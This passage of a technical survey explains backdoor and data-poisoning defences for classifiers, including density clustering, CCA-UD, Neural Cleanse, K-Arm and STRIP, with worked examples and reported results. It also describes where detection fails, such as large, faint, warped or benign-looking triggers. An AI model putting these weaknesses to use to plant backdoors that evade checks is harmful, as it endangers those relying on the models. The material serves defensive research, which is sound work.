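where d is the ordinary distance. Two points in a dense region keep roughly their ordinary distance. A point in a sparse region, however, lies at least its own core distance from every other point. According to *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019), this makes the clustering more robust to noise. Without it, a few scattered points between two groups could act as a bridge and join them.

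**Minimum spanning tree.** The algorithm then connects all n points with n − 1 links that have the smallest possible total mutual reachability distance. Removing the links from longest to shortest splits the points into smaller and smaller groups. This is equivalent to shrinking the radius r, which raises the density λ = 1/r that a group must have to stay connected.

**Condensed tree.** Most of these breaks remove only a stray point or two, so the user sets a minimum cluster size m. A break counts as a split only if both parts contain at least m points. If only one part does, it continues as the same cluster, and the other part's points drop out. Campello and colleagues suggest setting m equal to k, according to *FISHDBC* (2019), which presents a faster variant of the algorithm.

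**Stability.** Let λ₀(C) be the density at which cluster C first appears and λ(x) the density at which point x leaves it. The stability of the cluster is

S(C) = Σ (λ(x) − λ₀(C)), summed over all points x in C.

A cluster scores highly if it contains many points that stay together over a wide range of densities.

The final clusters cannot overlap, so HDBSCAN has to choose between a cluster and the smaller ones it splits into. It starts at the bottom of the tree. As *Automated Gadget Discovery in Science* (2022) describes the rule, if the children's stabilities add up to more than the parent's, their sum replaces the parent's score in the next comparison up the tree. Otherwise, the parent remains the better choice. Points outside the selected clusters are noise.

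### An example with eight points

Suppose the representations of one class have a single dimension. Points A to D are ordinary clean samples, E to G are poisoned, and H is clean but unusual. Let k and m both be 3. Each point counts as its own first neighbour, so its core distance is the distance to the second-nearest other point.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
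| Position | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 25 |
| Core distance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

A and B are 2 apart, but A's core distance is 4, so their mutual reachability distance is 4. One minimum spanning tree has the links B–C, E–F and F–G with length 2; A–B and C–D with length 4; D–E with length 8; and G–H with length 10. Some distances are equal, so other trees are possible, but they give the same clusters.

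The longest link is G–H. Removing it isolates H, which is smaller than the minimum size and drops out at a density of 1/10. Removing D–E at a density of 1/8 leaves groups of four and three points, so this is a genuine split. The clean group falls apart at 1/4 and the poisoned group at 1/2. The stabilities are

- 7 × 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.975 for the original cluster of eight,
- 4 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.5 for A to D, and
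- 3 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 1.125 for E to G.

The two smaller clusters have a combined stability of 1.625, more than their parent's 0.975, so HDBSCAN selects them and labels H as noise. The best two-way split under k-means would instead put H in the same cluster as the poisoned samples.

If the minimum cluster size were 4, removing D–E would no longer count as a split. The three poisoned points would drop out of the original cluster, and we could not apply any later rule to them as a group.

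### Dense groups and the minimum cluster size

Detecting backdoors with HDBSCAN assumes that samples with the same trigger form a dense group. This is plausible when the trigger is a fixed pattern and the network relies on it, because all the poisoned samples produce similar activations. The assumption is less safe when the trigger differs from sample to sample. Guo and colleagues expect the network to learn some common trace if one kind of processing produced all the triggers, but they acknowledge that the poisoned representations may vary more.

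Even when the assumption holds, the defender must choose a minimum cluster size without knowing how many samples are poisoned. With a minimum of 200, HDBSCAN could not return the 125 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 example as a separate cluster. With a much lower minimum, it may split the clean data into many small clusters, and the defender must decide whether each one is poisoned.

In the eight-point example, the clustering output doesn't show that E to G are poisoned. A group of near-identical clean photographs would also be small, dense and stable. A noise label isn't a better sign of poisoning, since H was labelled noise and was clean. Defences based on density clustering therefore differ mainly in the rule they use to decide which groups are poisoned.

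### Testing whether a cluster changes other predictions

Guo and colleagues designed their method, CCA-UD, to find both dirty-label and clean-label poison. For each class, it reduces the representations to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then runs DBSCAN. Guo and colleagues write that HDBSCAN would work as well. Chen and colleagues had also tried DBSCAN and found k-means faster and more accurate, but they reduced the dimensions differently and reported no results at the low poisoning rates where k-means has trouble.

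To judge a cluster, CCA-UD returns to the full representations and computes the difference between two averages:

β = (mean of the cluster) − (mean of trusted clean samples of the same class)

If the cluster is clean, β should be small and reflect ordinary variation within the class. If it contains clean-label poison, the class features largely cancel and β should consist mostly of the trigger's features. With dirty-label poison, β also contains features of the poisoned samples' original classes.

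The method then adds β to the representations of clean samples from all the other classes, sets any negative values to zero, and passes the results through the rest of the network. If nearly all of them are classified as the class under examination, CCA-UD flags the cluster. It also flags DBSCAN's outliers without testing them. Guo and colleagues say these are usually very few, but a rare clean sample like H would be among them.

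This rule directly tests what makes poison dangerous, its power to change the prediction for other inputs. It doesn't depend on cluster size or on false labels. Guo and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method, Cluster Impurity, which blurs the images in a cluster and checks whether their predicted labels change. Blurring works only if it destroys the trigger, and it can't expose clean-label poison, because the model still predicts the same label for those images when the trigger is gone.

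To use CCA-UD, the defender needs the model's weights and some trusted samples of every class, whereas activation clustering needs no trusted data. The test could also wrongly flag a clean subgroup with unusually strong features of its class, since adding those features to other samples might also change how the model classifies them.

Guo and colleagues tested CCA-UD on CIFAR-10 and on images of digits, traffic signs, clothing and faces, with up to 55% of the target class poisoned. They report that it outperformed activation clustering, Cluster Impurity and two newer detectors in every setting. But they counted only attacks that succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Weaker attacks can still be dangerous, and judging by the results for spectral signatures, their poisoned samples may be harder to separate from clean ones.

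### Growing a clean set from the largest cluster

Trusted samples are expensive in computer security because experts may have to analyse each file or network connection. Many security classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to examine. Earlier detectors, including HDBSCAN in a 2021 comparison, had worked poorly on raw malware features. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues therefore developed a defence that needs neither trusted samples nor a neural network (*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, 2024).

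They consider clean-label attacks, in which all the poisoned samples are harmless items correctly labeled "benign", and the backdoor makes the classifier accept malicious items. They first train a simple decision tree and keep only the features most useful for its classifications, 4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 out of about 2,300 for malware. This assumes that an effective trigger has to use features that are important for classification. They then cluster the benign samples with OPTICS, a density-based algorithm related to DBSCAN that handles clusters of different densities better.

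Severi and colleagues start with a clean set made up of the largest cluster and all the malicious samples. They train a model on this set and measure its loss, or prediction error, on each remaining cluster. They add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, retrain the model and repeat. A model that has not learned the trigger should have a high loss on poisoned clusters, so these should be left until last. The procedure stops once the set includes 80% of the clusters. The defender then either discards the rest or patches them by replacing their most important features with values drawn from the clean set.

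Severi and colleagues poisoned 0.1% to 5% of the network data and 0.5% to 4% of the malware data. Each range in the table covers the averages at these poisoning rates. The false positive rate here is the share of benign inputs that the final classifier labels malicious, not the share of clean training samples that the defence discards.

| Data and classifier | Remaining clusters | Attack success, no defence | Attack success afterwards | F1 of the classifier | False positive rate |
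|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, gradient-boosted trees | Discarded | 50.7% to 88.5% | 0% to 6.5% | 85.9% to 96.5% | 0.02% to 0.21% |
| Network traffic, gradient-boosted trees | Patched | 50.7% to 88.5% | 0% to 11.0% | 90.6% to 95.3% | 0% to 0.08% |
| Malware, LightGBM trees | Discarded | 24.5% to 98.7% | 6.2% to 21.0% | 98.2% | 2.0% to 2.1% |
| Malware, LightGBM trees | Patched | 24.5% to 59.4% | 25.1% to 68.2% | 98.3% | 1.6% to 1.7% |

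Discarding the remaining clusters worked well in both settings. Patching preserved more of the classifier's performance but did not stop the malware attack. With 2% of that data poisoned, the attack succeeded more often after patching (68.2%) than without any defence (59.4%).

The 80% cut-off is a rule of thumb, and Severi and colleagues also tried flagging clusters by how sharply the model's loss on them fell after they were added to the training set. Discarding the flagged clusters kept attack success at or below 7.0% at every poisoning rate on malware, but left it as high as 53.0% on network traffic. The loss-based rule discarded less of the clean data and improved the F1 score on network traffic, but a defender would need to know in advance which cut-off suits the data.

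The defence was much weaker against triggers designed to resemble ordinary network traffic. At the 80% cut-off, between 31% and 65% of the poisoned samples had entered the supposedly clean set, compared with at most 2.7% for the more conspicuous triggers. Severi and colleagues note that these attacks are less effective to begin with, but they still succeeded on 30% to 62% of triggered inputs without a defence and on 36% to 46% after the loss-based rule had flagged clusters to discard. Poisoned samples that resemble benign data may not form a separate dense cluster, and a model trained on benign data is less likely to have a high loss on them.

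The neural network results also qualify the claim that the method suits any classifier. With the conspicuous triggers and the 80% cut-off, 11% to 32% of the poisoned samples remained in the clean set. The resulting network had an F1 score of 46% to 65%, far below the tree-based classifier's on the same task.

### Clustering feature contributions and client updates

A cluster is easier to judge if the defender can see which input features distinguish it. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) therefore cluster the contributions of the input features to each prediction. Their networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so for any one input the network behaves like a linear formula. A feature's contribution is its value multiplied by the slope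 of the network's output with respect to that feature.

The method reduces these contributions with a form of principal component analysis and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It treats the largest cluster as normal and ignores the noise points. For every other cluster, it ranks the features by how much their average contribution differs from that in the largest cluster. An analyst then judges from the highest-ranked features whether the pattern is suspicious.

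Høyheim and colleagues tested this on a classifier of network connections, using a dataset of about 1.9 million records. They planted the trigger in 1% of the data. In the first experiment, the trigger was an unusual value of the maximum time-to-live field, which reflects how many more network hops a packet may make. HDBSCAN found two clusters among the connections the classifier called benign. All 3,233 connections in the smaller cluster had the trigger value, and only three in the larger cluster did. The trigger field also had the largest difference in average contribution.

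The second trigger used two fields, and clustering separated the triggered connections less completely. The smaller cluster contained 3,143 of them and the larger one 430, so about 12% of the triggered connections in the two clusters would have passed as normal. The two trigger fields still ranked highest, which was enough to identify the trigger.

Knowing the trigger fields also let Høyheim and colleagues remove the backdoor without retraining. They deleted the weights from these fields to the first hidden layer that were commonly part of triggered inputs' active paths, the chains of weights that carry a signal from an input feature to the output. Accuracy on malicious connections with the trigger rose from 5.2% to 90.9% in the first experiment and from 0% to 90.5% in the second. Accuracy on malicious connections without the trigger hardly changed.

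Høyheim and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They planted the backdoors themselves and used the same simulated dataset in both experiments. In the first experiment, the trigger value lay outside the field's normal range, so an analyst who found it had good reason to be suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or an innocent correlation, so the verdict depends on the analyst's knowledge of network traffic.

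HDBSCAN can also search for poisoned models instead of poisoned samples. In federated learning, a server averages the models that many clients have trained on their own data. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses HDBSCAN to cluster the clients' models by the angles between them. It sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the number of clients, so at most one cluster can exist. Assuming that most clients are honest, the server drops every model outside that cluster. Several groups of attackers with different backdoors can all fall outside the cluster, whereas a method with two fixed clusters might group some of them with honest clients. But an attacker can keep a malicious model at a small angle to the honest ones, so the server also scales down unusually large updates and adds random noise to the averaged model.

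## Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse (2019)

For each label, Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion to search for the smallest patch that makes a trained model assign that label to almost any image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the method reports a backdoor targeting that label and uses the patch as an estimate of the trigger.

### Why the target label is easier to reach

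A patch that makes a clean model label every traffic sign "stop" usually has to be large, because it must outweigh the shapes and colours of dozens of other signs. In a backdoored model, a trigger of a few pixels has the same effect. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as creating a shortcut from the other labels' regions of the input space into the target label's region.

Let δ(∀→i) be the smallest change that makes the model give label i to any input, and let |Tₜ| be the size of the trigger for target label t. The method relies on the inequality

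δ(∀→t) ≤ |Tₜ| ≪ δ(∀→i), for every label i other than t.

The trigger is a change that sends any input to t, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is also much smaller than the change needed for any clean label. This holds if the attacker kept the trigger small and no similarly small change sends any input to a clean label.

### Searching for a mask and a pattern

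Neural Cleanse describes a patch with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

calculated separately for each pixel, with the same mask value for all its colour channels. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 overwrites it. A BadNets patch uses only these two values, but gradient descent needs a mask that it can change by small amounts.

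For each candidate label yₜ, the search minimises

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ is low when the model gives the altered image the label yₜ. The mask size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so an opaque patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. The penalty λ|m| favours small patches, but if λ is too large, the patch stops working. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still receive the label yₜ.

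The search runs once for every label, so a model with ten labels yields ten patches. Gradient descent suits pixels because their values can change gradually. It is harder to apply to quantised models, which calculate with rounded numbers, and to text, for which *CSO-LLM* (2026) had its best results with a discrete method.

### Deciding whether a mask is suspiciously small

Some label always has the smallest mask, even in a clean model. To judge whether it is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It takes the median of the mask sizes, computes how far each size lies from that median, and takes the median of these distances. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

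A = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse marks a label as infected if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a model's ten labels have mask sizes 92, 88, 101, 95, 97, 90, 105, 86, 99 and 20. The median is 93.5 and the MAD is 5.5, so the denominator is about 8.15. The last label lies 73.5 below the median and has an index of about 9. The next highest index is about 1.4. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the last label a score of only 2.9, because its small mask inflates the standard deviation. One extreme value hardly changes the median or the MAD.

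Wang and colleagues state that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. But this applies to a single label, and a model has many, so a threshold of 2 does not guarantee that 95% of clean models pass. If clean mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall far enough below the median to be marked. A clean model would then have about a 21% chance of a false alarm with ten labels and a 63% chance with 43. These figures are only a guide, because real mask sizes can't be negative and need not be normally distributed.

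### Tests on six infected models

Wang and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in four image classifiers. One recognised MNIST digits, one German traffic signs from GTSRB, and two faces from YouTube Face and PubFig. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image, and poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data.

Neural Cleanse also tested two face-recognition models that other researchers had infected with the Trojan Attack. This attack doesn't require the original training data and uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons strongly. One trigger was a square and the other resembled a watermark. Each covered 7% of the image.

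All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean originals were all below 2. The two Trojan models came from the same original, so there were only five different clean models. Neural Cleanse found the correct target label every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in the YouTube Face model and one in the Trojan Square model. It again separated all the infected models from the clean ones when it searched with half of the test images instead of the training images.

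The table compares the planted triggers with the recovered ones. To measure their overlap, Wang and colleagues found the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger. They then divided the number of neurons common to both sets by the number in at least one of them.

| Model | Labels | Mask size, planted trigger | Mask size, recovered trigger | Overlap of neurons |
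|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

Every recovered trigger was smaller than the planted one, as the inequality predicts, and each worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the correct corner, though sometimes with missing pixels or different colours. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on mask size removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. In the Trojan models, the recovered trigger exposed a real shortcut but looked different from the attacker's trigger and lay elsewhere in the image.

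The search averaged 14.6 seconds per label for YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours for all labels on one graphics processor. For the Trojan models, a full search could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore added a shorter version, which runs a few iterations for every label and then continues only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks, plus 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread. The shorter version took 1.3 hours for YouTube Face. It still found the target label, and it flagged 9 clean labels instead of 23.

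### Repairing the model with the recovered trigger

Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger in three ways, one of which was to filter inputs. The filter measures the average activation of the neurons that respond most to the trigger and rejects any input whose average exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images on each BadNets model, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan models.

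Neuron pruning sets the output of these neurons to zero, starting with those that respond most strongly. On GTSRB, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly 0% and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. On Trojan Square, pruning the same share reduced the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender would have had only the recovered trigger to test with, and could have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

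Unlearning briefly retrains the model on images that carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels. Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the clean training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images, and trained for one pass. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger worked before unlearning, after it, and after the same retraining without the recovered trigger.

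| Model | Before repair | After unlearning with the recovered trigger | After retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Repairing the BadNets models required the recovered trigger, whereas training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor from the Trojan models. The largest loss of accuracy from unlearning was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB. Repairing clean labels that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged reduced accuracy by less than 1%. False alarms therefore do little harm if the defender repairs the model, but they matter more if the defender discards it.

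### Large, faint and variable triggers

A large trigger removes the gap that the inequality depends on. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB and found that detection failed once it exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 39% of the image on YouTube Face and 18% on MNIST. They explain that clean labels need larger masks when a model has many labels, so a larger trigger can still be detected. However, the area of the planted trigger alone doesn't determine whether detection works, because the model may also respond to a more compact pattern, as the Trojan models did.

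A faint trigger can still need a large mask. If an attacker blends a picture into a whole 32 × 32 image at 15% opacity, the mask size is 0.15 × 1,024, or about 154, which is nearly ten times that of an opaque 4 × 4 patch. No single mask and pattern can reproduce a trigger that warps the image, because warping moves existing pixels and so changes each image differently. The same is true of sample-specific triggers in general.

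Later tests confirm this weakness. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Neural Cleanse did well against BadNets but failed against more complex triggers. Across a mixture of attacks, it detected 53% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, 54% on GTSRB and 61% on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. It also flagged 13% to 18% of the clean models on these datasets, even though the researchers tuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and network design.

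Li and colleagues respond by searching for a common effect inside the network. A trigger may change each image differently and still shift the network's representations in the same direction. Their method, CEPA, gives each clean image x its own perturbation δₓ and looks for a single vector μ that describes the resulting shift. For a candidate target label t, it minimises the average of

−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²,

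where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to t and f is the representation at a chosen layer. A backdoor should produce an unusually long μ, with little variation around it. CEPA compares the labels on both measures and can use the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse.

Li and colleagues tested one model for each of four triggers, using ten clean images per class of CIFAR-10. At the fifth layer, the target label's index based on the length of μ was 27.5 for a patch, 7.1 for a warp, 7.5 for a faint chessboard across the image and 7.3 for a blended picture. The clean model scored 0.5. The results depended on the layer. At the thirteenth layer, the chessboard scored only 0.2, and the clean model reached 2.02 on the measure of variation. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and raising an alarm if any score reaches 2, but this rule would have flagged their own clean model.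 CEPA took about two hours, compared with 20 minutes to train the network.

UNICORN, another inversion method, uses extra neural networks to map images into a space where the trigger should look like a patch. Li and colleagues object that training these networks on clean data can take a lot of computation, especially when a model has many classes.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines classifiers that users adapt from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Instead of clean samples from the classifier's own task, it uses about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the task to search for a trigger for each class. It limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change, so the search can consider faint triggers that cover the whole image. Like Neural Cleanse, it looks for an outlier among the classes.

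### Source-specific triggers and similar classes

If the planted trigger works only on images from some classes, the recovered patch has to be larger to work on the rest too, so the target label may no longer stand out. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target labels separately. They detected a backdoor with one source class this way on MNIST, but the method requires 90 searches for ten labels and 999,000 for 1,000 labels.

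Neural Cleanse can be too slow to use even without searching pairs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that it took more than 55 hours on an ImageNet model whose trigger worked on every class. Stopping early, as in the shorter version, can discard the correct label. In one model with 14 labels, the target label's patch was still larger than most others after ten steps, so the search dropped that label. Early selection averaged only 58% accuracy on the paper's models from TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA.

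Their own method, K-Arm, treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label, or pair of labels, is one machine. K-Arm runs two rounds of optimisation on every machine, then picks one at a time to optimise further, favouring those whose patches are small and have been shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a label with poor early results can still be picked later. Shen and colleagues evaluated K-Arm on more than 4,000 TrojAI models and report 31% better accuracy than Neural Cleanse.

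K-Arm also addresses small masks in clean models. If two classes look alike, adding a distinctive feature of one to images of the other can change the predicted label without any backdoor. In a clean classifier of traffic-like signs, Shen and colleagues found that a small pattern resembling the central symbol of class 20 caused images of class 4 to be classified as class 20. Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a backdoor in this model.

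To recognise such cases, K-Arm searches in both directions. If two classes are naturally similar, a small patch should be enough to make the model mistake either one for the other. With a backdoor, it is usually easy to make the model mistake the source class for the target, but hard to do the reverse. This check could miss a backdoor between two classes that already look alike. K-Arm is also limited to small triggers, and Shen and colleagues exclude larger ones from their threat model.

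### Two classes and several infected labels

The anomaly index needs enough clean labels to establish a normal mask size. With two labels, it can't work. If the mask sizes are a and b, the median is halfway between them, and both lie |a − b|/2 from it. The MAD is therefore |a − b|/2, and both labels have an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Mask sizes of 20 and 95 give the same result as 94 and 95. If the sizes are equal, the index is undefined.

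With three labels, Neural Cleanse can single out a backdoored label only if the clean labels happen to have similar mask sizes. If the mask sizes are 20, 90 and 100, the smallest has an anomaly index of 4.7, but if they are 20, 70 and 100, its index is 1.1.

Detection can also fail when several labels are infected, because their small masks begin to look normal. If five of the ten labels in the earlier example had masks of about 20, the median would fall between the two groups and every label would score below 1. In practice, detection failed before half the labels were infected. Wang and colleagues could detect backdoors in up to 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult beyond 8 of 43. The search still found the correct triggers on GTSRB, and all the infected labels had smaller masks than the clean ones, so a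 person inspecting the patches could have noticed them.

Several triggers for one label complicate repair more than detection. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers with the same target label in a GTSRB model, a single search found only one of them. After three rounds of detection and repair, each trigger worked on less than 5% of images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes trigger inversion as quite effective on suitable models, which made up more than half of the programme's datasets. But it lists several triggers for the same label as a difficulty, along with triggers designed to be indistinguishable from ordinary features of the data.

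*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes a method that examines each class separately instead of comparing labels with one another. For each clean sample of a class, the method finds the smallest change that alters the predicted label. It then applies that change to the other samples of the class and records the share whose predicted labels also change. The average of these shares is called the expected transferability (ET).

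In a clean model, the smallest change depends on the sample and rarely works on another one. In a backdoored model, the trigger is likely to be among the smallest changes for many samples, so a change found for one will often work on others. For two random samples of a class, let P_both be the probability that each sample's change works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. Then

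ET = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither).

To see why, we can add the probability that the first sample's change works on the second to the probability that the second's works on the first. By symmetry, the sum is 2 × ET. Pairs that work in both directions count twice in this sum and pairs that work in only one direction count once, so the sum equals 2P_both + (1 − P_both − P_neither).

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when changes transfer in both directions more often than in neither. Xiang and colleagues use ½ as the threshold for every dataset. They judge each class separately, so the method works when there are only two classes or when several are infected. They report that it was effective on six image datasets. However, the claim that clean models stay below ½ is based mainly on experience with ordinary classifiers, and is proved only for a simplified linear case. Trigger size presumably still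 matters, because a large trigger may not be among the smallest changes that alter a label.

### Semantic backdoors

A semantic backdoor responds to a natural property of the input, such as racing stripes on a car, so there is no added pattern to recover. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies a broad version in which the attacker adds a different kind of image to one class. In the study, one model also classified fruit and vegetables as "horse". No small patch connects horses with fruit, so a search for an unusually small mask is unlikely to detect the backdoor.

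Their method needs more information than Neural Cleanse. They imagine a consumer protection authority that secretly orders a model from a training company. The authority supplies the training data and knows how the company should train the model. It first trains a pool of clean models and models with semantic backdoors. It then measures how much the outputs of the company's model differ from those of the clean models on a set of test inputs, and uses the pool to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

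Berta and colleagues tested pools of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using ordinary test images for the comparison, their method classified 26 to 28 of the 28 models correctly. K-Arm, the closest relative of Neural Cleanse in the test, classified 19 correctly at best and otherwise 13 or 14, no better than guessing. Berta and colleagues chose their measure of difference after trying many options on mostly the same models, so their method's figures may be somewhat optimistic.

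Detection was harder when the company trained its poisoned model to imitate a clean one. On a mixture of 50 models that included such cases, the method classified 74% correctly when it used ordinary test images and a large reference pool, and 86% when it used images generated from the inspected model. K-Arm classified half of these models correctly. The generator searches for images that the model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from the class's training images. For the poisoned "horse" class, it produced images that looked like fruit. This resembles trigger inversion, except that the search recovers a kind of input instead of a patch.

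Building the pool costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse it as long as the test task remains secret. The approach doesn't work for models that a company trains on private data, because the authority can't train comparable models. It could also raise a false alarm if the company had merely trained for less time than agreed to save money.

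## Screening inputs at run time with STRIP (2019)

STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") perturbs each incoming input in many random ways and flags it if the model's confidence in its answer stays unusually high. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger.

### Blending images and averaging entropy

Gao and colleagues designed the method for image classifiers. For each incoming image, it works as follows.

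1. Draw N clean images at random from a held-out set and superimpose each on a separate copy of the incoming image, using a weighted sum of the pixel values.
2. Run the N blended images through the model and record the probability it gives to every class.
3. Compute the entropy of each of these N predictions.
4. Average the N entropies.
5. Flag the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

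Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes. If the model has M classes and gives class i a probability of yᵢ for the nth blended image, the entropy of that prediction in bits is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, M,

and the score of the incoming image is the average of H₁ to H_N.

With ten classes, a prediction that gives each class 10% has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A prediction that gives the target label 99% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes has an entropy of about 0.11 bits.

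Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with an MNIST network that had learned to label any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time. During training, the square had appeared on many different digits, always with the label 7, so the network had learned to predict 7 from the square regardless of the digit. Blending in a second digit therefore didn't change the prediction. A clean 8 has no such dominant feature, so the strokes of a second digit can change the prediction.

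The formula measures how certain each prediction is, not whether the predictions agree. If the blends of a clean 8 produced confident predictions of 5, 3, 0 and 7, every entropy would be close to zero and STRIP would flag the image. The method therefore relies on blends of clean images being ambiguous enough to produce uncertain predictions.

### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

The defender has no triggered inputs to learn from, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues compute the scores of many clean images, fit a normal distribution to them, and set the threshold at the percentile that matches an acceptable false positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one CIFAR-10 test, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27, close to the 0.28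 in the paper. The defender can set each model's threshold using that model alone, without training others for comparison.

The normal distribution is only an approximation, because entropy can't be negative. In one MNIST test, a false positive rate of 0.05% would have required a threshold below zero, which no input could reach. In a later version of the method, the researchers ranked the clean inputs' scores instead. With 2,000 clean inputs and a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest score.

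### Results on three image datasets

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each combination of dataset and trigger, with 100 blends per image. The table gives the share of triggered images that STRIP missed with the false positive rate set to 1%.

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square of nine pixels | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
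| MNIST | Heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper states that a false positive rate of 1% always kept the miss rate below 1%, but the square trigger on MNIST is an exception. Clean MNIST images already had low entropy, so triggered images could not score much lower. The gap was wide on CIFAR-10, where, with the small pattern, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 bits and the highest of any triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

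STRIP also handled several cases that defeat or strain Neural Cleanse. When Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each with its own target label, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. When all ten triggers had the same target label, it separated clean and triggered images completely. STRIP doesn't compare labels, so the number of infected labels doesn't matter.

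The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and nearly all had a success rate of 100%. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) also tested STRIP on a GTSRB model released by the Neural Cleanse researchers. Its trigger worked on 97.44% of images. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a rate of 5%. Gao, Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the weaker backdoor, since a trigger that sometimes fails on ordinary images will also fail on some blended ones.

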